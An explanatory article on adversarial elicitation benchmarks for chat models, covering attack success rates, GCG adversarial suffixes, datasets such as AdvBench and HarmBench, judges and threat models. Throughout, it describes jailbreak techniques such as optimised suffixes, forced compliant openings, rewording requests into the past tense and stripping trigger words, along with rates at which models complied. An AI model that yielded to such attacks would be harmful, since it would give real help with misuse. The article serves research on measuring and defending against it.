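# Testing how well chat models resist misuse with adversarial elicitation benchmarks

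## What an adversarial elicitation benchmark is

An adversarial elicitation benchmark tests how easily someone can get a chat model to produce text that its developer trained it to withhold. The tester takes a fixed list of harmful requests, searches for prompts that get the model to comply with them, and reports the attack success rate, which is the share of requests for which the search succeeded. Developers and researchers cite this rate to claim that one model is safer than another, that a new safeguard works, or that a new attack beats an old one. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the rates often cannot support such conclusions.

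Adversarial elicitation benchmarks try to measure misuse resistance, which is how well a model withholds help with harm from a user who is trying to get it. This is narrower than good behaviour in general, because a model can be careful with millions of ordinary users and still give way to one who spends a week looking for the right prompt. A benchmark has to produce a number that other people can interpret, whereas red teaming, or attacking a system to see what breaks, needs only one example to prove that a weakness exists.

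### How a chat model answers, and why it refuses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text is "So long and thanks for" and the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Multiplying the probabilities at each step gives the probability of a longer string, so this model continues with "all the" about 34% of the time (0.44 × 0.77).

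A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program picks each token. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. At higher temperatures the answers vary. The probabilities depend on all the earlier text, and an attacker exploits the fact that a string that is very unlikely after one prompt can be likely after another.

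The probabilities come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, including some that its developer doesn't want it to repeat. In the next stage, instruction tuning, the developer continues the training on instructions paired with suitable responses, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describe a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training shifts the chat model towards answers with high predicted scores. In refusal training, the example responses and human comparisons favour declining harmful requests, so the model learns to decline them.

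Refusal training makes refusals likely but not certain, so one refusal is poor evidence that a model will refuse the same request every time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open model from 2023. The model complied with none of them when asked once. When they sent each request 100 times in exactly the same words, at an ordinary temperature, a judge model that scores how specific and convincing an answer is found at least one success for half of the requests. Some of the answers were incoherent or irrelevant, so the exact figure depends on the judge.

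The chat program adds text that the user doesn't see before passing the user's message to the model. It puts a system prompt, a set of instructions that fixes the model's role and tone, in front of the message and adds markers to separate the user's turn from the model's. An attacker typing into a chat window controls only the words inside the user's turn.

### Jailbreaks and the attacker's access

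A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the restrictions on a model's output. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as a direct attack, meaning that the attacker is the person using the model. Some jailbreaks are stories or role-play written by hand. Others disguise the request in a code or a less common language, or add a string of tokens found by a computer search. Prompt injection through a web page or an email is different because a third party plants the instructions, and the user is often the victim.

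How much an attacker can do depends heavily on access. Someone at a chat window can send prompts and read answers, which NIST's guide calls query access. A black-box attack uses only this access, with little or no knowledge of the system's internals. A programming interface may provide more, such as token probabilities or control over the temperature.

An attacker who has a model's weights, as anyone can once the developer publishes them, can mount a white-box attack. The attacker can compute the exact probability of any answer to any prompt instead of guessing it from the model's responses, and can compute a gradient, which estimates how small changes to the input would raise or lower that probability. The attacker can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, after which clever prompts hardly matter. White-box tests are still worth running because they show how well a model resists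 a very well-informed attacker, and because prompts found on open models sometimes work on closed ones.

A threat model is a written statement of these assumptions. Chouldechova and colleagues propose that a threat model for jailbreaking must specify what counts as a successful answer, which harmful requests are of interest, and what limits the attacker, such as resources, information and permitted methods. Without a threat model, a 30% success rate could describe attacks by an amateur with a browser or by a laboratory with the model's weights and a rack of processors.

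### A question from image recognition

The idea of testing chat models this way came from work on images. In 2013 two research groups independently showed how to use gradients to construct what became known as adversarial examples. For images, these are pictures changed so slightly that a person may not notice, but that a neural network misclassifies. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as clearly defined, for example as causing a misclassification without changing any pixel by more than 8 steps out of 255. Even this toy problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of attacks and defences.

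In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) extended the question to language models. Developers had shown that "aligned" models, meaning those tuned to be helpful and harmless, usually behave well with ordinary users. Carlini and colleagues asked whether this good behaviour survives when an adversary picks the worst input available. They used the attacks mainly to measure worst-case behaviour, not to model any particular criminal.

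Text was harder to attack than images. Pixel brightness is nearly continuous, so an attacker can follow the gradient and adjust thousands of pixels a little at a time. Tokens can't be adjusted this way because there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog", and a gradient mostly points to places where there is no token. Trying every possible string is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 different strings of twenty tokens.

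The 2023 experiments tested whether two existing search methods could make models emit short toxic phrases. ARCA, the better of the two, could change up to 30 tokens placed after an innocent question. It succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, which had no chat or safety training, 61% on a chat model without safety training, and 8% on Vicuna, which had some safety training. GBDA, the other method, succeeded in 1% of cases on Vicuna. At face value, safety training appears to have worked.

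Carlini and colleagues checked the search methods behind the low score on Vicuna by building puzzles whose solutions they already knew. For example, GPT-2 nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but if the earlier text has opened a bracket just before the name, a closing bracket becomes likely. The researchers used brute force to find strings that produce such rare continuations, which typically have a probability of one in a million, and then tested whether the search methods could find any string with the same effect. ARCA solved 11% of the puzzles and GBDA 3%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 31% and 10%. A method that misses nine in ten known solutions cannot show that Vicuna has no weakness, so the low score on Vicuna was close to uninformative.

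The same team got a much clearer result with images. They attacked models that accept a picture along with text, adjusting the pixels to make a chosen harmful opening more probable, and succeeded every time on every model they tried. They conjectured that a better search over text might do as well. Later the same year, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), made Vicuna reproduce 88 of 100 harmful strings exactly, while GBDA reproduced none in the same comparison.

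Those models are long out of date, but the reasoning still holds, because a low success rate can come from a strong model or a weak search, and the rate alone does not show which. The problem is harder to define for chat models than for image classifiers. Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition and that jailbreaks have no natural counterpart to the limit on pixel changes. Image researchers had a reason to keep the changes small, since turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an attack on a classifier. A dangerous answer is dangerous whatever the prompt looked like, so a jailbreak prompt can take any form. Rando and colleagues also noted that people still found worse failures by hand than automated methods did, which was not the case with images.

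### The parts of a test

Every benchmark of this kind has five parts, and each involves a choice that can move the final number:

- the target output, which is the text that the search tries to make the model produce;
- the requests, which stand for the misuse that the tester cares about;
- the search, which looks for prompts that bring the target output about;
- the judge, a person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as a success;
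- the count, which turns those decisions into a rate.

A harmless example shows how they fit together. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) defined an answer as unsafe if it contains the word "purple" and safe otherwise. They wrote thousands of questions that invite the word and trained three small open models to avoid it. When asked what colour you get by mixing red and blue, a model answered "purple" before the training. Afterwards it described a colour "intermediate between the two", which is evasive but correct.

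The request is one of many questions, in this case the one about red and blue, and the target output is an answer that starts with "Purple". The researchers ran the search using GCG with full access to the weights. They used ten training questions to look for an adversarial suffix, a string added after the question, that would make the model open with the target output. They then added the suffix to 285 questions that they had not used in the training or the search. The judge is a text match, so the attack succeeds on the red-and-blue question if the answer contains "Purple". The count is the number of successes divided by the number of questions.

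The best training method got all three models to avoid the word 100% of the time on the plain questions, so testing with those questions alone would have made the defence look perfect. The models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time when the suffixes were attached.

In symbols, if there are n requests, and J_i is 1 when the judge passes at least one answer to request i and 0 when it passes none, then the common form of the attack success rate (ASR) is

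ASR = (J_1 + J_2 + … + J_n) / n

The name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova and colleagues stress, the rate is based on the attacker's goals rather than individual attacks. If the tester tries ten suffixes on the red-and-blue question and one works, the question counts as a full success under this rule, even though the other nine attacks failed. Other rules, such as allowing one answer per request, can give very different rates for the same model.

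The purple test is easier to interpret than a real benchmark because a program can judge it without error by checking whether an answer contains the word "purple". It is also easier to defend against, since a filter that blocks every answer containing the word solves the problem completely without making the model itself any more robust. No fixed string of letters identifies dangerous advice, so the judge in a real benchmark only approximates what the tester means by harm.

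Kim and colleagues then tried to repair their models by training them further on questions with suffixes attached. The retrained models avoided the word 100% of the time, even with new suffixes from the earlier search. But when the researchers ran the search again on the retrained models, avoidance fell to 8.7% on one and to zero on another. On the third, it fell to 7.7%, but only after they changed how the search handled the chat format. For this reason, they treat a defence's score under any single attack as an upper bound on its strength. The training did make the attack require more computation. Against one model, the search originally needed a 20-token suffix and 100 steps; after both rounds of training, it needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps.

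## Deciding what the model must be made to say

In the purple test, an attack succeeded if the model said one particular word. A tester who cares about misuse needs a different goal, and published tests use quite different ones. Some require the model to reproduce a fixed phrase. Others require a compliant opening, an attempt to carry out a harmful request, or any output that a person or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) would flag as harmful. The same model can resist attacks well under one of these goals and badly under another, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which goal the tester used.

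Suppose that a developer has trained a model never to explain how to make pancakes. The four goals would then look like this:

| Goal | Success criterion | Success in the pancake example | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | The answer contains a fixed phrase, word for word | The model prints "Whisk two eggs into the flour" | A prompt can control the model's exact words |
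| Forced opening | The answer begins with a chosen compliant phrase | The answer begins "Sure, here is a recipe for pancakes" | A prompt can stop the model from opening with a refusal |
| Harmful behaviour | The answer attempts to comply with a given request | The model gives some pancake recipe, good or bad | A prompt can get past the refusal of that request |
| Harmful content of any kind | A person or classifier flags the output, whatever the prompt was | The model explains pancakes during a chat about breakfast | The model produces such content under the conditions of the test |

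### The two lists in AdvBench

AdvBench, a widely used set of targets that Zou and colleagues published with GCG, consists of two lists. The first contains 500 harmful strings, including insults, threats, false claims and dangerous suggestions, which range from 3 to 44 tokens and average 16. An attack on one of these strings succeeds only if the model outputs it exactly. The second list contains 500 harmful behaviours, which are instructions on the same themes, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to follow the instruction.

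The prompts also differ. When the target is a string, the search can fill the user's whole message with any tokens that work, so the message contains no request. For a behaviour, the search keeps the request as written and only adds a suffix.

Zou and colleagues count any attempt, however poor, because some models are better than others at tasks such as writing correct instructions. For example, a pancake recipe with salt in place of sugar would count. A person may still have to decide whether a vague answer is a refusal.

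Zou and colleagues wrote 100 strings and 50 behaviours by hand, then extended the lists by showing a chat model with no safety restrictions five examples at a time and having it write ten more. They picked outputs that most developers already try to prevent, without trying to settle what a model ought to withhold, and they expected the lists to need changes as developers' rules changed.

AdvBench has no separate score for forced openings, but the search on behaviours depends on them. Zou and colleagues considered making the search aim for one complete harmful answer to each request. But a request has many possible answers, and the one the tester writes down may be less likely than others that would serve just as well. It also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that works on many. They instead aimed for an opening that agrees to help and repeats the request, hoping that a model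 that starts this way will carry on. The search therefore optimises for the opening, although the judge scores whether the model complies.

Carlini and colleagues had already used a harmful opening as a stand-in for the full answer, partly to save computation. A search that uses the full answer has to generate it token by token and then trace the prompt's effect back through every step, while a search that uses a short fixed opening needs only one pass through the model.

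A target opening that repeats the request ties the model's agreement to that request. If the target is only the word "Sure", a search could succeed with a suffix that tells the model to forget the question and tell a joke, because the model could begin with "Sure" when agreeing to tell the joke.

In *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, Rando and Vaiter (2026) try only to make the model begin a harmful answer. They leave the request out of the prompt and search for a sequence of tokens that makes the first words of the answer as likely as possible. They offer this as a diagnostic, to learn whether training has left such sequences in the model and how hard they are to find. They don't present it as a realistic attack, because a model can produce the opening perfectly and then refuse to go on.

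### Why an exact match shows control but not harm

Suppose a search finds a prompt that makes the model print the target string "I have hidden your house keys". The model hasn't hidden any keys, and the person who ran the search has learned nothing, because they had to write the sentence before they could search for it. The same is true of the threats and false claims in AdvBench. In an even simpler case from Rando and colleagues, a prompt that asks the model to repeat a harmful passage might count as an attack under a loose definition, but it reveals no new weakness.

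Some words do harm by themselves, such as a slur shown to someone who didn't ask for it. But that harm depends on who reads the text, which an exact-match score doesn't measure.

The best evidence that exact matching measures control comes from an experiment with mostly harmless targets. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, took 200 first sentences from Wikipedia articles, 200 news headlines, 200 first sentences from company emails and 200 of AdvBench's harmful strings. For each, they used GCG to look for a 20-token nonsense prompt that would make a model reproduce the text exactly. These were their success rates on the smaller versions of two open models:

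| Target text | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | 66% | 40% |
| News headlines | 40% | 29% |
| Email sentences | 35% | 20% |
| AdvBench harmful strings | 81% | 55% |

One of the strings successfully elicited from Vicuna was a sentence about a genus of worms. A match on a harmful string is no better evidence that the model is dangerous than a match on that sentence.

Cherepanova and Zou were surprised that the harmful strings were the easiest to elicit, since both models had training meant to prevent such text. They suggest that the training doesn't carry over to prompts that look nothing like ordinary language. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the lists also differ in how predictable their sentences are. The Wikipedia sentences and the harmful strings, the two easiest lists to elicit, were on average more predictable to the models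 than the headlines and emails. This pattern held between lists, though not clearly between individual sentences. When the targets were random tokens, which are about as unpredictable as text can be, the success rate fell below 3%.

Length made an even bigger difference. For targets of up to ten tokens, Cherepanova and Zou succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna and 71% on Llama 2. For targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates were below 20% and 10%. Long strings are much harder because the probabilities of their tokens multiply. If a prompt makes each token of the target 90% likely, given the tokens before it, a model that samples its answer will produce the shortest string in AdvBench (3 tokens) 73% of the time (0.9³), one of average length (16 tokens) 19% of the time and the longest (44 tokens) 1% of the time. A tester could therefore raise or lower the score considerably by choosing shorter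 or longer strings, without changing how harmful they are.

Exact matching also counts near misses as complete failures. In one case, the target sentence described *Moskva* as the second and final studio album by the Russian pop group Glukoza. Vicuna reproduced the first half of the sentence, then credited the album to a different band. Another failed prompt produced an answer about cleaning services, and exact matching scores both outputs the same.

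For the same reason, a model can resist producing exact strings and still comply with requests. An attacker who wants a pancake recipe doesn't care whether it starts with whisking eggs or melting butter. Thousands of answers would do, and the attack only has to produce one of them. When Zou and colleagues ran AutoPrompt, an older search method, on Vicuna, it made the model produce only 25% of the strings but comply with 95% of the behaviours. A tester who had used AutoPrompt on the strings alone would have thought Vicuna fairly robust.

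The gap varies, though. GCG's two rates on Llama 2 were almost the same, at 57% for strings and 56% for behaviours, so a reader can't convert a score on strings into one on behaviours, even roughly.

### Looking for harm without a fixed target

A tester who targets an exact string, a forced opening or a harmful behaviour decides in advance what the model should be made to say or do. In general elicitation, the tester wants to know what harmful things a model produces and when, and may have no particular output in mind.

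One approach is to give a model ordinary text and see how it continues. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took 100,000 sentences from the web, cut each in half and had five language models continue the first half. The models, which included GPT-3, were plain text predictors with no refusal training. A commercial classifier scored the text for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to drive people out of a discussion. Depending on the model, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries was between 82% and 90% for toxic openings, and between 44% and 60% even for non-toxic ones.

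The experiment shows how easily a model produces toxic language when nobody is attacking it, but not how often this happens in normal use. Gehman and colleagues drew equal numbers of sentences from four levels of toxicity, so their collection is more toxic than the web as a whole.

Developers also want to find failures they haven't thought of, which a fixed list of targets does little to reveal. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions, a chatbot answer them and a classifier flag the offensive answers. They wanted fluent questions, which are closer than nonsense strings to what users might type. Of half a million questions, 3.7% drew an offensive answer, which gave them more than 18,000 failures to study.

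Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the question writer to provoke more offensive answers. The best version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but it kept exploiting the same weakness. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of its questions, which asked, for example, what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. In a test with fixed targets, raising the success rate from 3.7% to more than 40% would be clear progress for the attacker. But the questions with the 3.7% success rate were much more varied, so they may be more useful for finding unknown failures.

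People can also do this exploring. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks to discover, measure and reduce harmful outputs. They found that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types they tested showed no such trend. Open-ended red teaming can turn up kinds of harm that no list contains. But its results depend on who the attackers are and what occurs to them, so it is hard to compare one exercise with the next.

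The two approaches can also be combined by running an automated search for any output with a given property. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) searched for harmless-looking prompts that lead to toxic outputs, without fixing the outputs beforehand. They required every token in the prompt to have less than a 1% probability of being toxic, and at least one token in the output to have more than a 50% probability. They chose this rule over a neural toxicity classifier, which is less crude, because the search found text that fooled the classifier without being toxic. The rule is harder to fool, but it covers only harm that shows up in single words.

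A far simpler test is to send harmful requests as written, with no attack. When Zou and colleagues did this with 388 of their behaviours, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% and GPT-4 with 8.0%, while Claude 1, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 complied with none. Direct requests show whether refusal training works against someone who makes no effort to get around it. They also provide a baseline for attacks, because if a model complies with the plain request, its compliance after a suffix is added isn't evidence that the suffix worked.

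None of these tests measures whether the model can provide anything worth withholding. Testers use dangerous capability tests for that, which measure how well a model can do a hazardous task when it doesn't refuse. In the pancake example, the tester would cook the recipe. As Rando and colleagues note, no attack can extract a dangerous capability if the model lacks the necessary knowledge. A highly capable model that rarely gives in to attacks could therefore be a much greater concern than a weak model that gives in to every attack on AdvBench but is of little use to a criminal.

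### The argument over narrow targets

Broad goals are closer to what testers worry about, but they are much harder to measure. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that researchers should more often choose narrow targets that are easy to check. A typical test of harmful behaviours needs a varied set of requests, a stand-in target for the search and a language model as judge. Each involves many small decisions that can bias the result in unknown ways. If the judge is a commercial model, an update to it can change the scores even if the model under test stays the same.

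A broad goal can also make a developer's choices look like a lack of robustness. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a harmful behaviour. Schwinn and colleagues point out that some developers never trained their models to withhold such text, and these models may reproduce it without any attack. Counting these cases in an overall success rate makes the model look easier to break than it is.

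Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing only whether an attack can make a model use slurs when told to. A program can find slurs far more reliably than it can recognise dangerous advice, and researchers would have to handle less harmful material. Researchers could also measure how well a search makes the model produce a harmless target output.

Their most interesting suggestion is for the developer to train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. The tester then knows that at least one successful prompt exists, so a search that finds nothing has failed. Carlini and colleagues used the same idea when they exposed weak search methods with puzzles that had known solutions.

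Rando and colleagues make a similar case but separate two reasons for doing this research. They accept that a vague definition of harm can be good enough for warning people about a real vulnerability, as long as the danger is clear and immediate. For the scientific study of attacks and defences, they recommend well-defined problems on which researchers can measure progress. They add that if the field can't solve these, it has little hope of solving the vaguer ones.

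A target can be precise and have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a test that counts an answer as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A program could apply this rule without error, but the score would not measure safety. They distinguish the success criterion, which defines what the tester is looking for, from the judge, which applies it, so improving the judge does not fix a bad criterion. Even the usual criterion for harmful behaviours equates safety with refusing, an assumption that researchers increasingly question.

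Schwinn and colleagues discuss the same worry, and their examples considerably weaken the case for narrow targets. Some defences for image classifiers did well against tiny changes to pixels but failed when someone changed the colours. People also discovered that rewording a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past most leading chat models of the time, a weakness that automated searches hadn't found. Real attackers also face filters and monitoring around the model, which a simplified test leaves out. Researchers could make steady progress on a narrow target for years while systems remained open to other kinds of attack.

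A narrow test can rule models out if passing it is necessary for success on the broad problem. In image recognition, a classifier that confuses a cat with a dog after an invisible change to the pixels isn't robust, so the narrow test could rule models out even though it could never certify one as safe. Exact strings can't be used this way, because a model can print every string in AdvBench without giving anyone useful help. It can also refuse to print any of them while answering dangerous questions in its own words. Harmful behaviours are a better basis for claims about misuse, even though they are difficult to judge.

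Narrow targets are much more convincing as tests of the search method. If a method reliably recovers hidden keys from one model but rarely elicits the harmful behaviours from a similar one, the low success rate is some evidence that the second model is hard to attack.

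## Choosing the harmful requests

A tester who aims to elicit harmful behaviours must choose requests to represent all the misuse that a developer wants to prevent. Most testers use a published set rather than write their own, so the faults of a few sets have spread through much of the research. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, count more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or the main sets derived from them.

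### Four sets in common use

AdvBench's list of behaviours is the oldest of the four, and the later sets are largely attempts to repair it.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wanted *HarmBench* to be more varied than earlier evaluations, most of which had used fewer than 100 distinct behaviours. They had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four developers, then wrote requests by hand, guided by the summary. They tried to exclude requests that many people would make for good reasons, such as requests for code that encrypts files, which is as useful to a security engineer as to an extortionist.

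HarmBench raises the concern that a search engine could already answer many of the requests in earlier sets. One of its authors searched Google for ten minutes and found answers to half of 20 random requests from AdvBench. HarmBench therefore includes 100 "contextual" requests, each with a passage of specific background, and the same kind of search found answers to none of the 20 sampled. Attacks succeeded considerably more often on the contextual requests than on HarmBench's other text requests, so a tester who leaves them out will probably report a lower success rate.

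In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tried to remove duplicates and requests that no written answer could fulfil. They also paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, they paired a request to plan a fake charity with one about businesses that have misused donations. If a model refuses both, it may be reacting to the topic rather than the harm.

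Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found requests in earlier sets that nobody could answer, such as one that asks whether the user's symptoms mean cancer but lists no symptoms. They compared five companies' policies, chose six categories that all five forbid, and dropped any request from earlier sets that at least one of nine popular models readily answered. They also required answers that a person with internet access could write within an hour, which makes the answers easier to check and safer to publish. But Mazeika and colleagues saw this property as a weakness, because a success on such a request can't show that the model gave away anything that wasn't already on the web.

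| Set | Harmful requests | Categories | Origin of the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (behaviours) | 500 in the paper, 520 in the released list | No fixed categories | Mostly model-written, from 50 handwritten examples |
| HarmBench | 510, of which 110 include an image | 7 | Handwritten, guided by developers' policies |
| JailbreakBench | 100, plus 100 harmless partners | 10 | 55% new, 18% from AdvBench, 27% from HarmBench and a related competition |
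| StrongREJECT | 313 | 6 | 70% new, 10% from AdvBench, the rest from other sources |

Because the sets borrow from one another, similar results on all four are weaker confirmation than they look.

### Repeats and rigid wording

Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests were for bomb-making instructions. A model that reliably refuses requests on this one topic therefore improves its score by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for refusing a request that appears only once.

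Golchin and Wetter looked for repeats by giving every pair of requests a similarity score, with 1 meaning identical. More than 45% of AdvBench's requests scored at least 0.95 against another request. Since there is no agreed threshold for counting requests as duplicates, they ran the same check on an equally large sample of school maths problems. At a looser threshold of 0.85, nearly 94% of the maths problems were unique, compared with only about 11% of AdvBench's requests and 84% of HarmBench's.

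Golchin and Wetter argue that repeated requests make models look safer than they are. This is true only if the models refuse those requests. If the repeated requests are about bomb-making, for example, and an attack happens to work well on that topic, they make the models look less safe than they are. In both cases, the list contains far fewer independent tests than requests.

Repeated requests in AdvBench are one reason researchers often use a subset of only 50. This saves a great deal of computation but leaves a wide margin of error. It also makes results harder to compare, because two papers that each report a score on "50 requests from AdvBench" may have used different ones. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that many researchers who use part of a set say little or nothing about how they chose it.

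Even requests on different topics can be too alike. Beyer and colleagues point out that the common sets consist mostly of short English requests with a repetitive structure, each sent as a single message. They suspect this narrowness creates blind spots and helps explain why simple attacks such as translation have worked. Adding requests doesn't necessarily help. HarmfulQA, for example, has nearly 2,000, but it includes groups of 20 that follow one template.

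When Zou and colleagues' adversarial suffixes failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one of them spent up to 30 seconds rephrasing each request, and nearly all of the attacks then succeeded. This was one person working on one old model, but it suggests that many of the failures depended on the particular wording of the request. A tester who tries only one wording of each request can't detect this.

### Trigger words

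In the earlier example, a developer trained a model never to explain how to make pancakes. If every test request contains the word "pancake", the model can get a perfect score by refusing whenever that word appears. But it might still give the recipe to anyone who asks how to fry a thin batter of eggs, flour and milk.

Golchin and Wetter argue that AdvBench and HarmBench are full of words such as "steal" and phrases that announce the user's bad intentions, which someone seeking help with a crime would have good reason to avoid. They had a language model remove these cues from the requests while keeping the harmful purpose. A judge model then counted an answer as a success if it was both harmful and usable in real life. The mean success rate rose from 4% to 88% on both AdvBench and StrongREJECT, and from 11% to 79% on HarmBench.

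These jumps are large, but trigger words can't explain all of the increase. The rewriting also moved people and institutions from the real world into invented settings, such as a game, which is a familiar kind of jailbreak. The experiment therefore compares direct requests with requests that already include an attack. Isolating the effect of the words would require changing them while keeping the setting the same. Both researchers work for Labelbox, a company that sells data to AI developers and so has an interest in finding fault with free datasets. Still, their results show that a low success rate on the original wording is poor evidence that a model will recognise the same purpose in other words.

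At least one real case supports the complaint that the requests are too blunt. The man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT, among other things, how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025, *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*). None of the four sets is designed to detect this kind of misuse, in which each question looks innocent by itself.

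JailbreakBench pairs its harmful requests with harmless ones, which provides a partial check on whether a model is only reacting to trigger words. If a model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, it is probably doing more than matching words. However, Chao and colleagues warn that some of the harmless requests are borderline, so developers may reasonably disagree about whether a model should answer them.

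### Requests that aren't clearly harmful

Content validity is the extent to which a test's items represent what the test is supposed to measure. For a set of harmful requests, this means the tester must have good reason to call compliance with them misuse.

Chouldechova and colleagues checked this for a set of 160 requests from another team's large comparison of jailbreaks. The set has ten requests in each of 16 categories, which that team drew from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Without any attack, the requests "succeeded" 31% of the time on Llama 2 and 52% of the time on Vicuna. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate was 80% to 94%.

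Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that benign ones explained such rates more simply than very unsafe models did. One request in the adult category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering these would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

The political category was no better. The set's creators had reported that attacks succeeded there more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI's policy banned political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests with the version of the policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, was borderline in seven and would not break it in two. Llama 3 refused the one request in the first group. Many of the requests are questions about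 whether the model *can* help with a campaign, so a model can answer "yes" without producing any campaign material.

These are one team's judgements, and a stricter reader might count most of the borderline cases as violations. But if eight of the ten requests succeed, at least seven of those successes aren't clear violations. The 80% success rate therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the models readily break OpenAI's rules on politics. It also can't show that the models are weaker on politics than on, say, crime, because nobody has made the requests in the two categories equally difficult.

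A request can also break one developer's rules but not another's. Beyer and colleagues found questions in AdvBench about drugs that are illegal only in some places. They recommend using only requests that most or all developers would want their models to refuse. This is sensible for comparing models from different companies, but less helpful to a developer testing whether its model follows its own, possibly stricter, rules. That developer needs requests based on its current policy and has to review them whenever the policy changes.

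### Questions that safe models answer anyway

Some sets cover plainly dangerous subjects but can't test safeguards. WMDP is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions that measures knowledge relevant to misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Brown and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on it, and although both models have strong safety training, they answered more than 99.9% of the questions without refusing. Most of the questions are related to misuse but don't break developers' policies. WMDP may still be useful for measuring a model's knowledge, but its scores can't show whether a safeguard works, because an attacker has almost no refusals to overcome.

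HarmBench has nearly the reverse problem. Its requests about weapons and cybercrime do draw refusals, but Brown and colleagues found that most of the models they tested, including weak ones, scored above 80% on them with a simple jailbreak. They concluded that a set for testing safeguards needs questions that meet three conditions:

- weak models without safeguards can't answer them;
- strong models with safeguards refuse them;
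- strong models can answer them when they are willing to.

Very few questions meet all three criteria. Brown and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to turn WMDP's questions into 4,800 questions that were more harmful. They kept the 4,042 to which several strong models that did not refuse gave the same answer, and then narrowed those to the 1,227 that Claude refused. After they removed the questions that weak models could answer, only 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions remained.

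The second condition depends heavily on whose model does the refusing. When Brown and colleagues asked models the 50 biology questions directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3%, mainly because they refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 65% of the time and o3-mini 78%. The last two may have had weak safeguards, or their developers may never have meant them to refuse such questions, and the scores alone don't show which. Any set filtered by one company's refusals will partly measure how closely other companies agree with that company about what to refuse.

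### Leaked and renewed sets

Once a set is public, its requests can end up in the safety training of later models, by accident or design. A model may then refuse every request in the set yet be no harder to misuse in other ways. Chao and colleagues suggest training models on the successful attack prompts they collect and publish. That may well make models safer, but it also makes those prompts less useful as a test.

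In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 requests for developing attacks and defences and 410 for the final test. They forbid tuning on the test requests or on any with the same meaning. A random split of AdvBench would give much less protection against tuning to the test, because many near-duplicate requests would end up on opposite sides of the split.

It is hard to say how much leakage has distorted published scores. Beyer and colleagues give some evidence of leakage, but for the compliant openings that searches try to elicit, not for the requests themselves. A tester can check for leaked requests by writing new, equally harmful ones on the same topics. If a model refuses the published requests much more often than the new ones, leakage is a likely cause.

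Beyer and colleagues propose releasing new test sets regularly, for example every quarter. Writing them by hand would be slow, so Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) automated much of the work in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They started with 200 HarmBench requests and ran existing attack methods on four small open models to produce a large pool of attack prompts. They then selected 500 prompts that worked on as many of the four models as possible, and tested other models with those same 500. Anyone can rerun the process with newer attacks and models to produce a new set.

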